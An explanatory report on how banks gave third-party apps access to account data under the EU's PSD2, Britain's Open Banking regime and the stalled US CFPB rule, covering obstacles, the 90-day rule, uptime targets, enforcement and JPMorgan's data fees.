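The EU's technical standards prohibited dedicated interfaces from creating obstacles for third parties and gave examples, but banks and third parties still disagreed about particular screens and forms. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which had drafted the standards, answered many of these questions in an opinion of 4 June 2020 (EBA/OP/2020/10).

A central question was whether banks could insist on redirection, where an app sends the customer to her bank to log in. This gives the bank control of the most delicate part of the process. The EBA decided that banks could insist on it unless the way they did it added unnecessary friction. One login on a page that works well on a phone should be acceptable. But PSD2 entitles third parties to rely on the login methods that a bank gives its own customers, so a bank would find it much harder to defend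 sending a customer who normally logs in with her fingerprint to a website that asks for a password she has forgotten.

The EBA (2020) treated several other steps more strictly:

- **Typing in an account number.** A bank created an obstacle if it redirected the customer to its own pages and then made her enter her IBAN, an international account number of up to 34 characters. Once she has logged in, the bank knows which accounts are hers and can show her a list.
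- **Repeated authentication.** Making her prove her identity more than once was usually an obstacle, although a service that combined two actions could sometimes justify two checks.
- **Checking her consent again.** The bank could not add its own check of the permission she had already given to the third party.
- **Extra registration.** Since an authorised firm already had a digital certificate, a bank could ask it to register as well only where this was technically necessary for a secure connection.

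The registration rule matters most to firms that connect to many banks. If 200 banks each asked an aggregator to fill in a two-hour form, the aggregator would spend 400 hours, or about ten working weeks, on forms before any customer could connect.

According to a question submitted to the EBA, some banks looked for a way around the ruling on account numbers. They thought it applied only to their own pages, so they could still require the third party to supply the IBAN with each request. The customer would then have to type the same number into the app instead of the bank's page.

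Repeated authentication also remained in dispute. A payment app may first ask the bank for a list of the customer's accounts, so that she doesn't have to type an account number, and then ask the bank to make the payment. In *EBA Q&A clarifies strong customer authentication requirements in open banking solutions*, the law firm Ganado Advocates describes a 2025 query about customers who had to authenticate fully at both steps. Payment firms had complained that the same customers had an easier time when they paid through the bank directly. Another question put to the EBA in 2025, from the Czech Republic, was whether a bank could refuse to carry out a payment that a customer had already approved in the bank's app unless she then manually returned to the third party's app. A customer who stopped after approving the payment might reasonably think she had paid.

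The EBA told national regulators to make banks remove obstacles "within the shortest possible time". According to The Paypers' *EBA opinion on regulations to ensure PSD2 accounts ease of access*, the EBA observed in a later opinion that some banks still had not done so.

### The 90-day rule

Strong customer authentication means proving one's identity in at least two ways, for example with a password and a code sent to a phone. PSD2 required it when a customer looked at her account online, directly or through an app. The technical standards let banks skip it for basic account information, but only for 90 days at a time. An app therefore lost access every 90 days until the customer authenticated with her bank again. Banks could not waive this limit, and the EBA's 2020 opinion confirmed that it was not an obstacle.

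According to the FCA's guidance, the rule was meant to make customers consider from time to time whether they still wanted to share their data. This was reasonable, because someone who had forgotten about an app might otherwise never notice that it was still reading her account.

The 90-day renewal period ran separately for each app at each bank. A customer who connected two apps to each of four banks had eight permissions to renew, or about 32 renewals a year. Authenticating to make a payment did not restart the period. If a business owner missed a renewal while on holiday, her accountant could lose access to her account data just before a tax deadline.

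Several organisations reported the number of customers that apps were losing. One third party with many users gave Open Banking figures showing that it lost about 13% of its active customers every 90 days. If that rate held and nobody came back, the firm would keep only 57% of its customers after a year. The rule also broke about 30% of its connections, a problem it did not have with screen scraping.

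Other estimates were higher. One trade association told the FCA that its members lost 20 to 40% of customers at the 90-day mark, according to Finextra's *FCA boosts open banking by removing 3 month re-authentication requirement*. Wilson (2022) wrote in *Explaining changes to the 90 day rule for open banking access* that many businesses reported losing more than half of theirs. Wilson worked for TrueLayer, which sells open banking connections.

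All these figures came from firms that wanted the rule changed, and they don't separate customers who found the login too much trouble from those who no longer wanted the app. For customers who no longer wanted the app, the rule worked as intended. A fair test would have given some customers a simple question in the app and others the full bank login, then compared how many stayed. But even the lowest estimate is a heavy loss for a service that depends on continuous access, and Open Banking found that several large technology and accounting firms were reluctant to enter the market because of the rule.

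Some third parties made the problem worse. OBIE's *Improving Customer Journeys* criticized some of them for taking customers through the whole consent process every 90 days, although many banks offered a shorter renewal. Apps using the first version of the British standard had no renewal process. Of the 4.2 million permissions that customers approved under that version up to July 2019, an estimated 2.3 million were renewals, so the total was a poor measure of how many people were joining open banking.

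One proposed solution was for the app to authenticate the customer on behalf of all her banks at once. But this would probably have required a contract with each bank, which PSD2 was meant to make unnecessary.

Britain changed the rule first. Under the FCA's *PS21/19* (2021), published that November, a customer authenticates with her bank when she first connects an app. After that, the app asks her every 90 days whether she still agrees, and she no longer has to go back to the bank. According to *SCA-RTS*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, banks could choose whether to adopt the change, but the FCA might make it compulsory if they used the old check to hinder third parties. The new rule came into force on 26 March 2022, and the FCA wanted most banks to adopt it by 30 September, according to The Paypers' *OBIE agrees with FCA's delay to 90-day SCA rule change* (2022).

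The EU made a smaller change but left banks less choice. In April, the EBA (2022) proposed requiring banks to skip the extra authentication for account information apps under certain conditions. Customers would still have to authenticate with the bank, but every 180 days instead of every 90. FIN's *SCA amendments to apply from 25 July 2023* (2022) reported the final rules. If an app lost 13% of its customers at each renewal, it would keep 76% of them after a year with the longer interval, instead of 57%. The British version should keep even more customers where banks adopt it, because answering a question in an app is easier than logging in to a bank.

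### What the banks said in their defence

Banks had to build these interfaces for free, often on old computer systems, and help firms that might take their customers. UK Finance (2025), the banks' trade association, complained that the cost of open banking and other payment reforms had too often been poorly understood, making it hard for firms to plan and invest. The complaint is plausible, since the company that wrote the British standards spent far more than its original estimate.

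The economics consultancy Oxera made a fuller case in *The (unmet) potential of Open Banking* (2023), which Ulster Bank hosts on its developer website. Oxera argued that free access creates weak incentives, and that banks and customers bear the cost of fraud while third parties have no incentive to prevent it.

The argument about fraud is only partly right. Under PSD2, a third party that is liable for an unauthorised payment must compensate the bank. But if a criminal tricks a customer into paying him through an app that works perfectly, the app's owner may have no duty to share the loss, even if a warning or a short delay might have prevented it. The bank therefore has good reason to want more checks on risky payments.

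These reasons do not justify every extra step. Asking a customer who has already logged in to type her account number does little to stop fraud. The cost of an interface does not explain a second authentication, because the bank has to build and maintain that too. Having to provide access for free better explains slow projects and plain interfaces than added screens.

### Obstruction or poor execution?

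Most of the British delays look like poor execution. Banks usually warned the CMA or the trustee before they missed a deadline, and they gave specific explanations. Bank of Ireland changed its plan several times before missing the July 2022 deadline for sweeping, but it finished another item, international payments, ahead of schedule. Gordon (2023) wrote for the CMA in *Bank of Ireland's delay in implementation* that the bank had "engaged constructively".

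But poor execution and self-interest can be hard to separate, because a company can obstruct its rivals without planning to, simply by giving their access a low priority. Santander may have been right to put the safety of Cater Allen's customers first each time it postponed the move, but it had chosen to tie open banking to a large and risky computer project. A bank that stood to gain from open banking might have looked harder for another way.

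Comparing competitors' access with the access a bank gives its own customers provides better evidence. An outage that takes down both the bank's website and its API for an afternoon is probably a fault, but if customers must authenticate once to pay through the bank and twice to pay through a competitor, someone designed that difference or decided not to fix it. Timing also matters, because before June 2020 a bank could honestly have believed it was allowed to ask for an IBAN on its own pages, but it had much less excuse a year later.

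Even this would not prove intent. A regulator would probably need internal documents to do that, such as test results showing that customers gave up at a particular screen and a later decision to keep that screen. But regulators did not have to prove intent to find a breach. The EU's standards prohibited obstacles whatever the bank's motive, and the CMA praised Bank of Ireland's cooperation in the same letter in which it found that the bank had broken the Order.

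## How was the quality of access measured and enforced?

EU rules required a bank's interface for third parties to work as well as the bank's own website and app, which gave regulators a definite standard to test. Banks also had to publish performance figures so that others could check. If the interface failed, the bank had to let third parties in through its customer website instead, unless its regulator had exempted it. The consequences for banks that fell short of the standard varied a great deal between countries.

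### Turning "access" into a number

The EU's technical standards for PSD2, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), applied from September 2019. A bank that built a dedicated interface had to:

1. keep it as available and as fast as the interfaces its own customers used, with the same level of support;
2. set performance targets at least as strict as those for its customer interfaces;
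3. measure the results and publish them every quarter, alongside the figures for its customer interfaces.

National regulators had to monitor the targets.

Most banks have both a website and a mobile app, and the EBA decided that a bank's API should be compared with the better of the two. Respondents to a consultation had disagreed about this, and some wanted to compare the API with whichever channel the customer normally used. Under the EBA's rule, if a bank aims to have its mobile app working 99.9% of the time and its website 99%, it must aim for 99.9% on its API, even for customers who never open the mobile app.

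The EBA's *Guidelines on the conditions to benefit from an exemption* (2018) also set out what to measure each day: the interface's uptime and downtime, its average response time, and the share of requests that ended in an error caused by the bank. Planned maintenance counted as downtime.

The standards let regulators presume an outage when five consecutive requests went unanswered "within 30 seconds", but didn't make clear whether that limit applied to each request or to all five. In its *Response to consultation on the Guidelines on the conditions to be met*, the European Payments Council, which represents banks and other payment firms, took it to mean 30 seconds for each request and argued that the clock should start only once a request had reached the bank. The final guidelines set a total of 30 seconds for all five requests, which could come from different apps, and counted downtime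 from when the bank received the first.

Under this test, one successful reply resets the count, so an interface that left four requests unanswered, answered the fifth and repeated that pattern would fail 80% of the time without ever counting as down. The error rate might not show this either, because it counts the error messages a bank sends, and an unanswered request produces none. The test would also not detect an outage at a small bank that receives one request a minute, because five requests would never arrive within 30 seconds, however long the interface was broken. Third parties could still prove an outage in other ways, but they would need good records of their own.

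None of these figures measured how many customers gave up, so they would not reveal an interface that answered every request instantly but lost customers at an unnecessary second login. Some respondents wanted the EBA to track how many customers third parties kept, but the EBA decided that banks could not measure this. A bank that wanted an exemption from the fallback instead had to provide other evidence, such as customer tests or screenshots, that its login process did not put people off.

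Even the duty to publish was vague, because the standards did not specify what period the figures had to cover. The EBA's *Period to be covered by statistics pursuant to Article 32(4)* (2023) records that a national regulator asked about this in January 2023, when the standards had been in force for more than three years.

### How much downtime does 99.5% allow?

Parity has the same weakness for reliability as for data, because a bank can comply by matching a poor customer interface. Open Banking Limited's *Key Indicators for Availability & Performance* (2025) points out this problem and recommends that British banks also meet a fixed minimum. The company based its availability benchmark on the best results among the nine banks at the end of 2018.

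The CFPB's 2024 rule in the United States also used 99.5%, but for requests rather than time. Each month, a bank's interface would have had to answer at least 99.5% of requests within a commercially reasonable time, either by supplying the data or by explaining why it had not. Banks would have had to publish the result monthly.

| | EU technical standards | UK benchmark | US rule of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
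| Minimum | As good as the bank's best customer interface | 99.5% of the time in each quarter | 99.5% of requests in each month |
| Planned maintenance | Counts as downtime | Counts as downtime | Excluded, if reasonable and announced in advance |
| Legal force | Binding | Recommended | Binding as written |

In a 30-day month, a target of 99.5% allows 3.6 hours of downtime and a target of 99.9% allows 43 minutes. The British target applies to a whole quarter, and Open Banking Limited's *Availability and performance* (2026) puts the downtime it allows at about 11 hours. A bank's interface could be down from 8am to 7pm on the day before a tax deadline and still meet the target if it worked for the rest of the quarter. An evaluator with a single 40-hour working week to test an AI model before release would lose more than a quarter of the time if access were down for 11 of those hours.

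Counting requests puts more weight on busy periods. If an interface receives a million requests in a month, the American rule allows 5,000 failures. That could be a one-hour outage at midday, when there are 5,000 requests an hour, or a total of 25 hours of outages at night, when there are 200. This measure is closer to what customers experience, but it gives little protection to someone who needs the data at 3am.

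### What the British figures show

British banks report their results to Open Banking Limited, which publishes them every month. According to Open Banking's *API Performance Stats*, third parties made about 2.9 billion successful requests in September 2026, while 0.48% of requests, or roughly 14 million, failed. Average availability was 99.51%, and the average response took about a third of a second.

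Some banks did much worse than the average. Most functions at Coutts, a private bank, were available 96.67% of the time, equivalent to a full day of downtime in the month. Bank of Ireland's 97.33% is equivalent to about 19 hours. Both banks thus exceeded in one month the 11 hours of downtime the benchmark allows for a whole quarter. Several other brands reported availability at or near 100% for every function.

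The figures above count all functions equally, but Open Banking also publishes a version weighted by the number of requests each function receives, which puts average availability at 99.79%. On that measure, Bank of Ireland's function for listing a customer's accounts was available 99.31% of the time, equivalent to only five hours of downtime. The weighted figure is more useful to a regulator who wants to know whether most requests got through, but a firm that depends on a rarely used function would learn more from the unweighted one.

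Banks also publish their own comparisons. Santander's *Our performance and availability* shows its API, website and mobile app all working nearly 100% of the time from April to June 2026. But in the national statistics for September, its API was available 98.83% of the time, which means more than eight hours of downtime. An outside firm can spot such a drop because the national figures appear every month, although it has to trust the banks' own measurements.

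Access was far less reliable at the start. FF News' *Open Banking Revolution on hold as Banks fail to prioritise fixing outages* reports an analysis by Growth Street, a small-business lender, which found average availability of 83% in the first three months of 2019, down from 95% in the previous quarter. The gap between 83% and 99.5% is large enough that most of it is probably real, although Growth Street wanted better access and its method may differ from the current one. Publishing the figures may have helped raise availability, but the banks also had seven years to fix their systems.

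### The fallback and its exemption

The EU standards included a fallback because publishing bad figures might embarrass a bank but would not help a customer whose app had stopped working. Under Article 33 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389*, if a bank's dedicated interface failed, third parties could use its customer website or app until the bank had fixed the problem. The bank had to be able to identify the third parties. They had to tell the bank they were using the fallback, keep logs of the data they read, and justify their use of it if the regulator asked.

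Banks disliked having outside software on their customer websites, and building a secure way to identify it cost money. The standards offered them a way out. A national regulator had to exempt a bank from providing the fallback if its dedicated interface met four conditions:

- It met the standards on parity, targets and obstacles.
- The bank had designed and tested it to the satisfaction of third parties.
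- Third parties had used it widely for at least three months.
- The bank had fixed any problems without undue delay.

The third condition, that an interface be "widely used", was hard to meet in countries with few or no authorised third parties. The EBA declined to set a number for it. A bank whose interface had no users could still win an exemption if it had taken every reasonable step to attract them and there were no third parties to attract. Critics replied that this reduced "widely used" to "widely available". The decision was fair to banks in small markets, but it meant a regulator might exempt an interface before anyone had relied on it.

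Regulators could punish a bank by revoking its exemption. They had to do so if the bank broke the standards and failed to fix problems promptly for more than two consecutive weeks. The bank then had up to two months to build the fallback. This meant paying for a second means of access and accepting the outside software it had hoped to keep off its website. Unlike a fine, which can leave access as bad as before, this penalty eventually gives third parties a working connection.

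The threat of losing the exemption is better at deterring neglect than at helping anyone during an outage, because an exempt bank has no fallback ready when its interface breaks. Even if the regulator revoked the exemption at the first opportunity, after two weeks, the bank could take another two months to provide the fallback, so third parties might have no access for about two and a half months. A small payment firm could go out of business in that time. A bank whose interface failed for 13 days, recovered briefly and then failed again might also argue that it had never reached the two-week limit.

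Britain kept this system after leaving the EU, and the FCA grants and revokes exemptions. The FCA's *Article 33 Contingency measures for a dedicated interface* gives a bank up to six months after launching a new interface to have the fallback ready. New interfaces often have the most faults, so third parties may lack a fallback when they are most likely to need one.

### Uneven enforcement in the EU

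The EBA could interpret the rules, but it relied on national regulators to enforce them against banks. In June 2020 it ruled on which extra steps were unlawful obstacles. Many banks then removed them, but others did not. The EBA's *Opinion of the European Banking Authority on supervisory actions* (2021), dated 18 February, set out what regulators should do about the banks that had not complied.

The European Banking Authority (EBA) expected national regulators to check their banks' progress and, by 30 April 2021, to order any bank that still had obstacles to remove them. Each regulator could set a later deadline for its banks to comply. If a bank missed that deadline, the EBA expected stronger measures, such as fining the bank or revoking its exemption from providing a fallback interface. A bank could therefore keep an unlawful obstacle in place for well over a year after the standards took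 effect before it faced any penalty.

PSD2 left penalties to each member state, so a bank that required an unnecessary login could receive a fine in one country and only a letter in another. A third party working across the EU might have to complain to several regulators about the same fault and wait for each to investigate.

A later case suggests that some regulators were reluctant to act even when the rules gave them little choice. Someone told the EBA that customers had been unable to pay through a bank's dedicated interface for more than two weeks, and that the national regulator had given an "evasive response" to a request to revoke the bank's exemption. The EBA answered in *Revocation of ASPSP's Exemption from the Contingency Mechanism* (an ASPSP is a bank or other account provider) that the regulator must revoke the exemption if the interface was generally unavailable for that long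 while the customer website still worked. The complaint gives only one side and names neither the bank nor the country. But a mandatory sanction is much less effective if a regulator can choose not to apply it.

### Orders without fines in Britain, small penalties in Australia

The CMA had no power to fine a bank for breaking its 2017 Order. It could write a public letter, issue directions with new deadlines and outside supervision, or ask a court to enforce the Order. A bank that defied the court would risk contempt. Businesses that lost money because of a breach could also sue, but they would find it hard to prove how many customers they had lost because of a missing feature. The FCA could already fine banks, but under the separate rules on payment services.

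All nine banks eventually finished, and there were few enough of them for the trustee to follow each one closely. But a bank that fell behind could spread its costs over a longer period, and the CMA had no quick way to make the delay expensive.

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has since given the CMA the power to fine companies up to 5% of their worldwide turnover for breaking its orders, or up to £1 billion for a bank with turnover of £20 billion. The power took effect in January 2025, too late to show whether the threat of a fine would have sped up the nine banks.

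When Australia's scheme started, a court could already fine a company up to the greatest of A$10 million, three times the benefit it had gained, or 10% of its annual turnover. The ACCC can also issue infringement notices, which a company can pay without going to court or admitting that it broke the law. Bank of Queensland paid A$133,200 in 2022 after allegedly missing a deadline to start sharing data. In 2025, National Australia Bank, one of the country's four largest banks, paid A$751,200 for four alleged failures to share credit limits accurately or at all.

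The NAB case concerned inaccurate data, which uptime figures cannot detect. An interface that returns the wrong credit limit within a third of a second still counts as available, but a lender that relies on that limit could offer a customer too much or too little credit. The error will be found only if someone compares the data with the bank's records or a customer notices it.

The penalties were small. NAB was earning roughly A$7 billion a year, or about A$800,000 an hour, so its penalty was less than an hour's profit. The publicity may have hurt it more. An infringement notice is quick and spares the regulator a long court case, but on its own it gives a large bank little financial reason to improve its data.

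### The new EU Payment Services Regulation

The EU is replacing PSD2 with a new directive, PSD3, and a Payment Services Regulation that will apply directly in every member state. According to DLA Piper's *PSD3 and PSR* (2026), the European Parliament and the Council, which represents member states, reached a provisional agreement on 27 November 2025. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reported that the Council formally adopted both texts on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0.

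Neither text was law at that point, because Parliament still had to approve them at second reading. The chair of its economic committee had said she would recommend accepting them without changes. The Regulation's measures will begin to apply 18 to 21 months after publication, according to *Ue*, a report by the news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor. If the EU published the text in January 2027, they would start between July and October 2028, more than eight years after the EBA first ruled on obstacles.

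PwC Legal's *EU RegCORE Client Alert* (2026) explains that dedicated interfaces will become compulsory and that the law itself will list prohibited obstacles. The list is not exhaustive, so regulators can also act against obstacles that nobody has thought of yet. Most of the examples in Binar's online summary of the agreed text repeat the EBA's 2020 opinion, but banks will find a regulation harder to dispute than an opinion. A ban on requiring strong authentication "more times than necessary" still leaves room to argue about what is necessary.

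Enforcement should also become more consistent, because the Regulation harmonises administrative fines and other sanctions, according to HSF Kramer's *The new EU payments rulebook*. Zammit and Savona, of the law firm WH Partners, note that the EBA will write new technical standards on performance, uptime and fallbacks. The details of the 30-second test could therefore change. National regulators will still have to investigate the banks, and common penalties will make little difference where a regulator does not want to impose them.

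The Regulation will also require banks to monitor transactions for signs of fraud, at both the paying and the receiving end, and they may be liable if their monitoring fails. Customers will gain a right to a refund when a criminal tricks them by impersonating their bank. Clifford Chance's *Impact of PSD3* (2026) adds that firms will share more information about fraud and that a free check of the recipient's identity will cover all credit transfers.

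These duties give banks more reason to delay or question payments, including those made through third parties, but a reluctant bank could also use them as an excuse. Suppose a bank stops 1% of the payments its customers make directly and 5% of those they make through other firms' apps. Criminals may prefer the apps, or the bank may be treating its competitors' payments more harshly. A regulator could compare payments of similar size to similar recipients and check how many of the stopped payments were fraudulent. If the bank stopped a much larger share of honest payments made through the apps than of those made directly, its fraud controls would be obstructing the apps.

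## What happened in the United States when the mandate stalled?

The 99.5% standard in the CFPB's 2024 rule never became enforceable against any bank. In October 2025 a federal court stopped the agency from enforcing the rule. JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, had already agreed on a price with Plaid for data that the rule would have made free. Customers mostly kept their connections, but banks and aggregators now settle the terms in private contracts.

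### A regulator that turned against its own rule

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 law on financial regulation, requires banks to give consumers their account information on request. In 2016, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) began work on rules to implement it, which it finished in October 2024. Forcht Bank in Kentucky, the Kentucky Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, sued the CFPB the same day.

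The new Trump administration then changed the agency's leadership. On 30 May 2025 the CFPB asked the court to strike down its own rule, a move that *Open Banking Is On Ice* (Poindexter and Quamme, 2025) calls a "rare step." That left the Financial Technology Association, a trade group whose members include Plaid, to defend the rule.

Two months later the CFPB changed course again and asked the court to pause the case while it rewrote the rule. It cited "recent events in the marketplace", as American Banker's *What's next in the fight over the CFPB's open banking rule?* reports. In July JPMorgan had told aggregators that it would start charging them. Cryptocurrency backers had complained about the fees, including Donald Trump Jr. and David Sacks, then the White House's crypto adviser, according to Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Likely to Take Quicker Route in Revising Open Banking Rule* (2025).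 The CFPB's *Personal Financial Data Rights Reconsideration* (2025), published that August, asked for public comment on four issues, including fees and who may request data on a customer's behalf.

The first compliance deadline, which the court had moved from April to June 2026, was still in effect when Judge Danny Reeves barred the CFPB on 29 October 2025 from enforcing the rule until the agency finished reconsidering it. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Kentucky's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) explains that banks would otherwise spend money preparing for a rule the agency was already replacing, and could not recover that money from the government.

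The rewrite was slow too. The CFPB expected to run out of money in early 2026 and considered issuing a new rule without the usual public comment. In January, Bloomberg Law's *CFPB Returns to Full Open-Banking Rewrite After Cash Infusion* (2026) reported that the agency had returned to the ordinary procedure after receiving $145 million. On 30 March the Sixth Circuit paused the appeals over the rule and ordered the banks to report on the rewrite every 60 days, according to Orrick's *Sixth Circuit pauses appeals challenging CFPB’s open banking rule pending rulemaking* (2026).

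By mid-August 2026 the CFPB had sent a proposed rule to the White House office that reviews federal regulations. Consumer Finance Monitor, a law firm's blog, noted that such reviews ordinarily take no more than 90 days. The text was not yet public, so accounts of its fee provisions come from people who spoke to reporters. In November 2025 they expected the CFPB to let banks charge only enough to recover the cost of sharing data. By June 2026 the reported plan was to make a certain number of requests free and allow fees after that, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Open Banking Regulation in 2026* (2026). Once published, the proposal would still have to go through public comment before it became a rule.

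### Is a budgeting app a "representative"?

The Dodd-Frank Act defines a "consumer" as the customer or any "agent, trustee, or representative" acting for her. The CFPB's 2024 rule treated any third party that completed the rule's authorisation procedure as a representative. If that reading is wrong, Section 1033 does not require banks to share data with budgeting apps or aggregators.

The banks argued that Section 1033 covered only customers themselves, so the wider definition did not apply. Even under that definition, they said, a representative must owe the customer a duty of loyalty, as a trustee does, and a company doing ordinary business with her does not. The Financial Technology Association replied that a representative, in the ordinary sense, is anyone who acts on another person's behalf. It also noted that Congress had told the CFPB to promote standardised, machine-readable formats,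 and inferred that Congress expected outside firms to use the data.

Judge Reeves thought the banks would probably win this argument, on the principle that "a word is known by the company it keeps". Agents and trustees both owe a duty of loyalty, so a representative probably does too. The act's legislative history gave the other side little support, because its only mention of the section is a remark in a Senate report that consumers would get access to their own financial information.

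This reasoning is plausible, but if a representative must closely resemble an agent or a trustee, it is hard to see what the word "representative" adds. American firms had also been collecting account data for customers since the early 2000s, so Congress could have named or excluded them, but it did neither. The judge was deciding only whether the banks were likely to succeed, so a final ruling could differ.

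Under the narrow reading, a customer could still download her transactions and upload them to a budgeting app herself, but she would have to repeat this every few days, and few people would keep that up.

The judge also found that the CFPB had probably failed to consider the combined effect of several parts of the rule on data security. For example, the rule required banks to share payment details and let them refuse a risky firm only on narrow grounds, while leaving screen scraping legal. The Financial Technology Association responded that the agency had dealt with each of these issues. A regulator can fix this kind of fault by analysing the risks properly and explaining its choices, but if it lacks legal authority, Congress has to change the statute.

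The rewritten rule may have the same problem. In November 2025, Bloomberg Government reported that the CFPB was unlikely to limit access to firms with a duty of loyalty to the customer. Without that limit, the new rule would depend on the same reading of "representative" that the judge doubted, and a bank challenging it could quote the CFPB's own May 2025 brief. Banks might be less inclined to sue if they were allowed to charge fees. A law that opened AI models to "researchers" without defining the word would be open to a similar challenge.

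### Could the agency ban fees?

Section 1033 does not mention cost. The banks argued that an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it can make companies build an expensive service and offer it free to other businesses. The CFPB agreed after it switched sides, and added that the 2024 rule had dismissed even reasonable fees in a "conclusory fashion".

The Financial Technology Association relied on the words "shall make available", which come with no condition about payment. It also defended the ban on fees as sensible policy. While writing the rule, the CFPB had asked for a workable definition of a reasonable fee, and nobody had supplied one. Banks would also have a motive to use fees to keep third parties out.

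The court order sets out these arguments but makes no separate finding on them, so it remains unclear whether the CFPB can ban fees. Both sides can point to the statute's silence on fees. Congress did not require banks to provide data for free, but a right to one's data would mean little if a bank could charge $50 each time. A cap based on cost would avoid both extremes, although someone would have to audit the banks' costs. In its August 2025 notice, the CFPB asked about caps and whether all customers should bear the cost or only those who share their data, according to Morrison Foerster's *On Reconsideration* (2025).

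Berry (2026) reported in *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* that experts expected either the banks or the financial technology firms to sue, depending on the details of the fees.

### What JPMorgan wanted to charge for

JPMorgan complained about the volume of data requests. It counted 1.89 billion in June 2025, according to EMARKETER's *How JPMorgan’s ‘open banking’ fees are playing out*. PYMNTS's *Plaid and JPMorgan Reach Customer Data Sharing Agreement* describes an internal memo, obtained by CNBC, in which the bank attributed only 13% of the requests to customers' own actions. An employee wrote that the requests were "massively taxing our systems". On those figures, customers prompted about 250 million requests that month, and software made the other 1.6 billion or so in the background.

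The case for charging is that somebody has to pay for the computers, security and staff. If access is free, the bank pays, and an app's owner has no reason to limit its requests. A JPMorgan spokesperson told Reuters that fees would "incentivise more responsible data access behaviours", as quoted in BIIA's *Industry fears fees will hand advantage to incumbents over challengers*.

But the 13% figure measures how often a customer prompted a request, and many background requests are useful to her. An app that warns her before she goes overdrawn has to check her balance while she is asleep. Plaid held that consumers should be able to share their own data freely with anyone they choose. The fullest answer on background requests came from a coalition of financial technology, crypto and retail groups, who argued in a joint letter that many products need real-time data to provide the service customers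 have authorised. American Fintech Council's *Fintech, Digital Asset, and Merchant Groups Urge CFPB* (2026) summarises the letter.

Some of the traffic could still be waste. If an app checks an account every hour and the account changes twice a day, at least 22 of the 24 requests return nothing new. The share of background requests that found new data would be a better measure of waste than the 13% figure.

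A cap on requests, like the EU's limit of four background refreshes a day, can also reduce waste without a charge. The CFPB's 2024 rule would have let recognised industry standards define reasonable limits on request frequency.

### When a price keeps firms out

JPMorgan planned to charge each time a third party accessed a customer's account data, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Consumer Regulator Weighs Allowing Banks to Charge Data Fees*. CNBC estimated that this could cost Plaid up to $300 million a year. Dividing $300 million by all the requests JPMorgan would receive in a year at June's rate gives about 1.3 cents a request. Other aggregators made some of those requests, so Plaid's average price would have been higher.

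At 1.3 cents a request, a budgeting app that refreshed an account four times a day, with one request each time, would owe about $19 a year for each linked account. A free app might not earn that much from a customer. The fee would be negligible for a lender that checks an applicant's account once.

The $300 million estimate also looks high compared with the likely cost. According to the court order, the CFPB acknowledged that complying with the rule would cost banks up to $47 million a year. Even if that was the cost to a single large bank, $300 million from one aggregator would be more than six times as much. The comparison is rough, because $300 million was a press estimate of the opening price and JPMorgan may have had costs that the CFPB did not count, but it still gives reason to ask for the bank's figures before accepting that the fees only recovered costs.

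The aggregators reportedly negotiated the price down, but the contracts are secret, so outsiders cannot compare the final fees with JPMorgan's costs. According to EMARKETER, the fees vary with how the data are used. Sending an account number takes the same computing power whatever the app does with it, though some uses may cost the bank more in other ways, for instance if payments bring more fraud. A bank that prices by use can charge the most for services that compete with its own, such as payments that bypass its credit cards.

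### Plaid signed, and others followed

At first the aggregators and the firms that use them were united in refusing to negotiate, according to Bloomberg Government's *JPMorgan-Plaid Data Fee Deal Shifts Open Banking Battlefield* (2025). A trade association whose members included Plaid was preparing to sue JPMorgan. But on 15 September 2025, JPMorgan and Plaid announced a renewed agreement that included fees. "The biggest player has already caved," said Dan Quan, a former CFPB official who now invests in start-ups.

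JPMorgan also signed contracts with Yodlee, Morningstar and Akoya, a bank-owned data-sharing network. Together with its Plaid contract, these covered more than 95% of the data requests JPMorgan received. By April 2026 its agreements covered all the aggregator traffic on its API, according to American Banker's *On the day of a would-be deadline, open banking is in flux* (2026).

Plaid had a strong reason to settle, because millions of Chase customers used its connections every day. Those customers also gave it some leverage, since they would have complained to the bank if their apps had stopped working. A start-up with 2,000 users has almost no leverage, and a university group studying an AI model might have even less, because no customer would miss its work.

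Plaid said it had no plans to pass the fees on to the firms that use its connections. Small apps are protected from the fees only as long as Plaid keeps to that. A new aggregator would have to pay JPMorgan without Plaid's income from other business, so the fees could also protect Plaid from competition. Lacey Aaker of Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, warned that letting very large companies set the first terms gives them "a structural advantage".

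The reported plan for a free allowance could help small firms or do nothing for them, depending on how the CFPB designs it. Suppose each company got a million free requests a month. A small app that connected directly to a bank would pay nothing, but one that used Plaid would share Plaid's allowance with thousands of other apps. If each customer had a separate allowance instead, an app's size would not matter, but an app that refreshed its data often could use up the allowance within days. The coalition that wrote to the CFPB in July 2026 opposed any such threshold and said that large banks were already throttling access.

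Private fees may become harder to remove the longer they last. Justin Schardin, an analyst at CFRA, told Bloomberg Government that the CFPB would struggle to ban fees again once banks were charging them. PNC, another large bank, was also considering fees.

Banks kept opening APIs after the mandate stalled. Truist agreed in March 2026 to move its customers to a secure connection through Plaid, and many other banks have similar contracts. Banks want to end screen scraping, and their customers want the apps. This is fair evidence that access can grow without an enforceable mandate when banks gain from it. It is weaker evidence about firms that gave up or never started because of the fees, and those firms are hard to count. Visa closed its American open banking business the day after the CFPB published its August notice, and BIIA reports speculation that the threat of fees was the reason.

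### Ways around the banks' terms

An aggregator that dislikes a bank's price can go back to screen scraping. In late 2025 Wells Fargo and PNC told Trustly, an aggregator, to stop scraping their customers' data and connect through Akoya. Trustly removed Wells Fargo's logos but kept scraping, according to American Banker. Akoya has asked the CFPB both to ban scraping and to let banks charge reasonable fees. A ban would make customers' passwords safer, but if banks could also charge fees, aggregators would lose their main alternative to paying. The GUARD Financial Data Act, a bill in Congress, would instead stop banks from blocking scrapers unless the customer had opted out.

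Consumer Finance Monitor suggests that state attorneys general might also try to enforce the CFPB's rule, because the rule is still in the federal code and the order's final instructions restrain only the CFPB. They would have to overcome Judge Reeves's view that the rule probably exceeds the statute, and a passage in the opinion that describes the remedy as postponing the rule's effective date.

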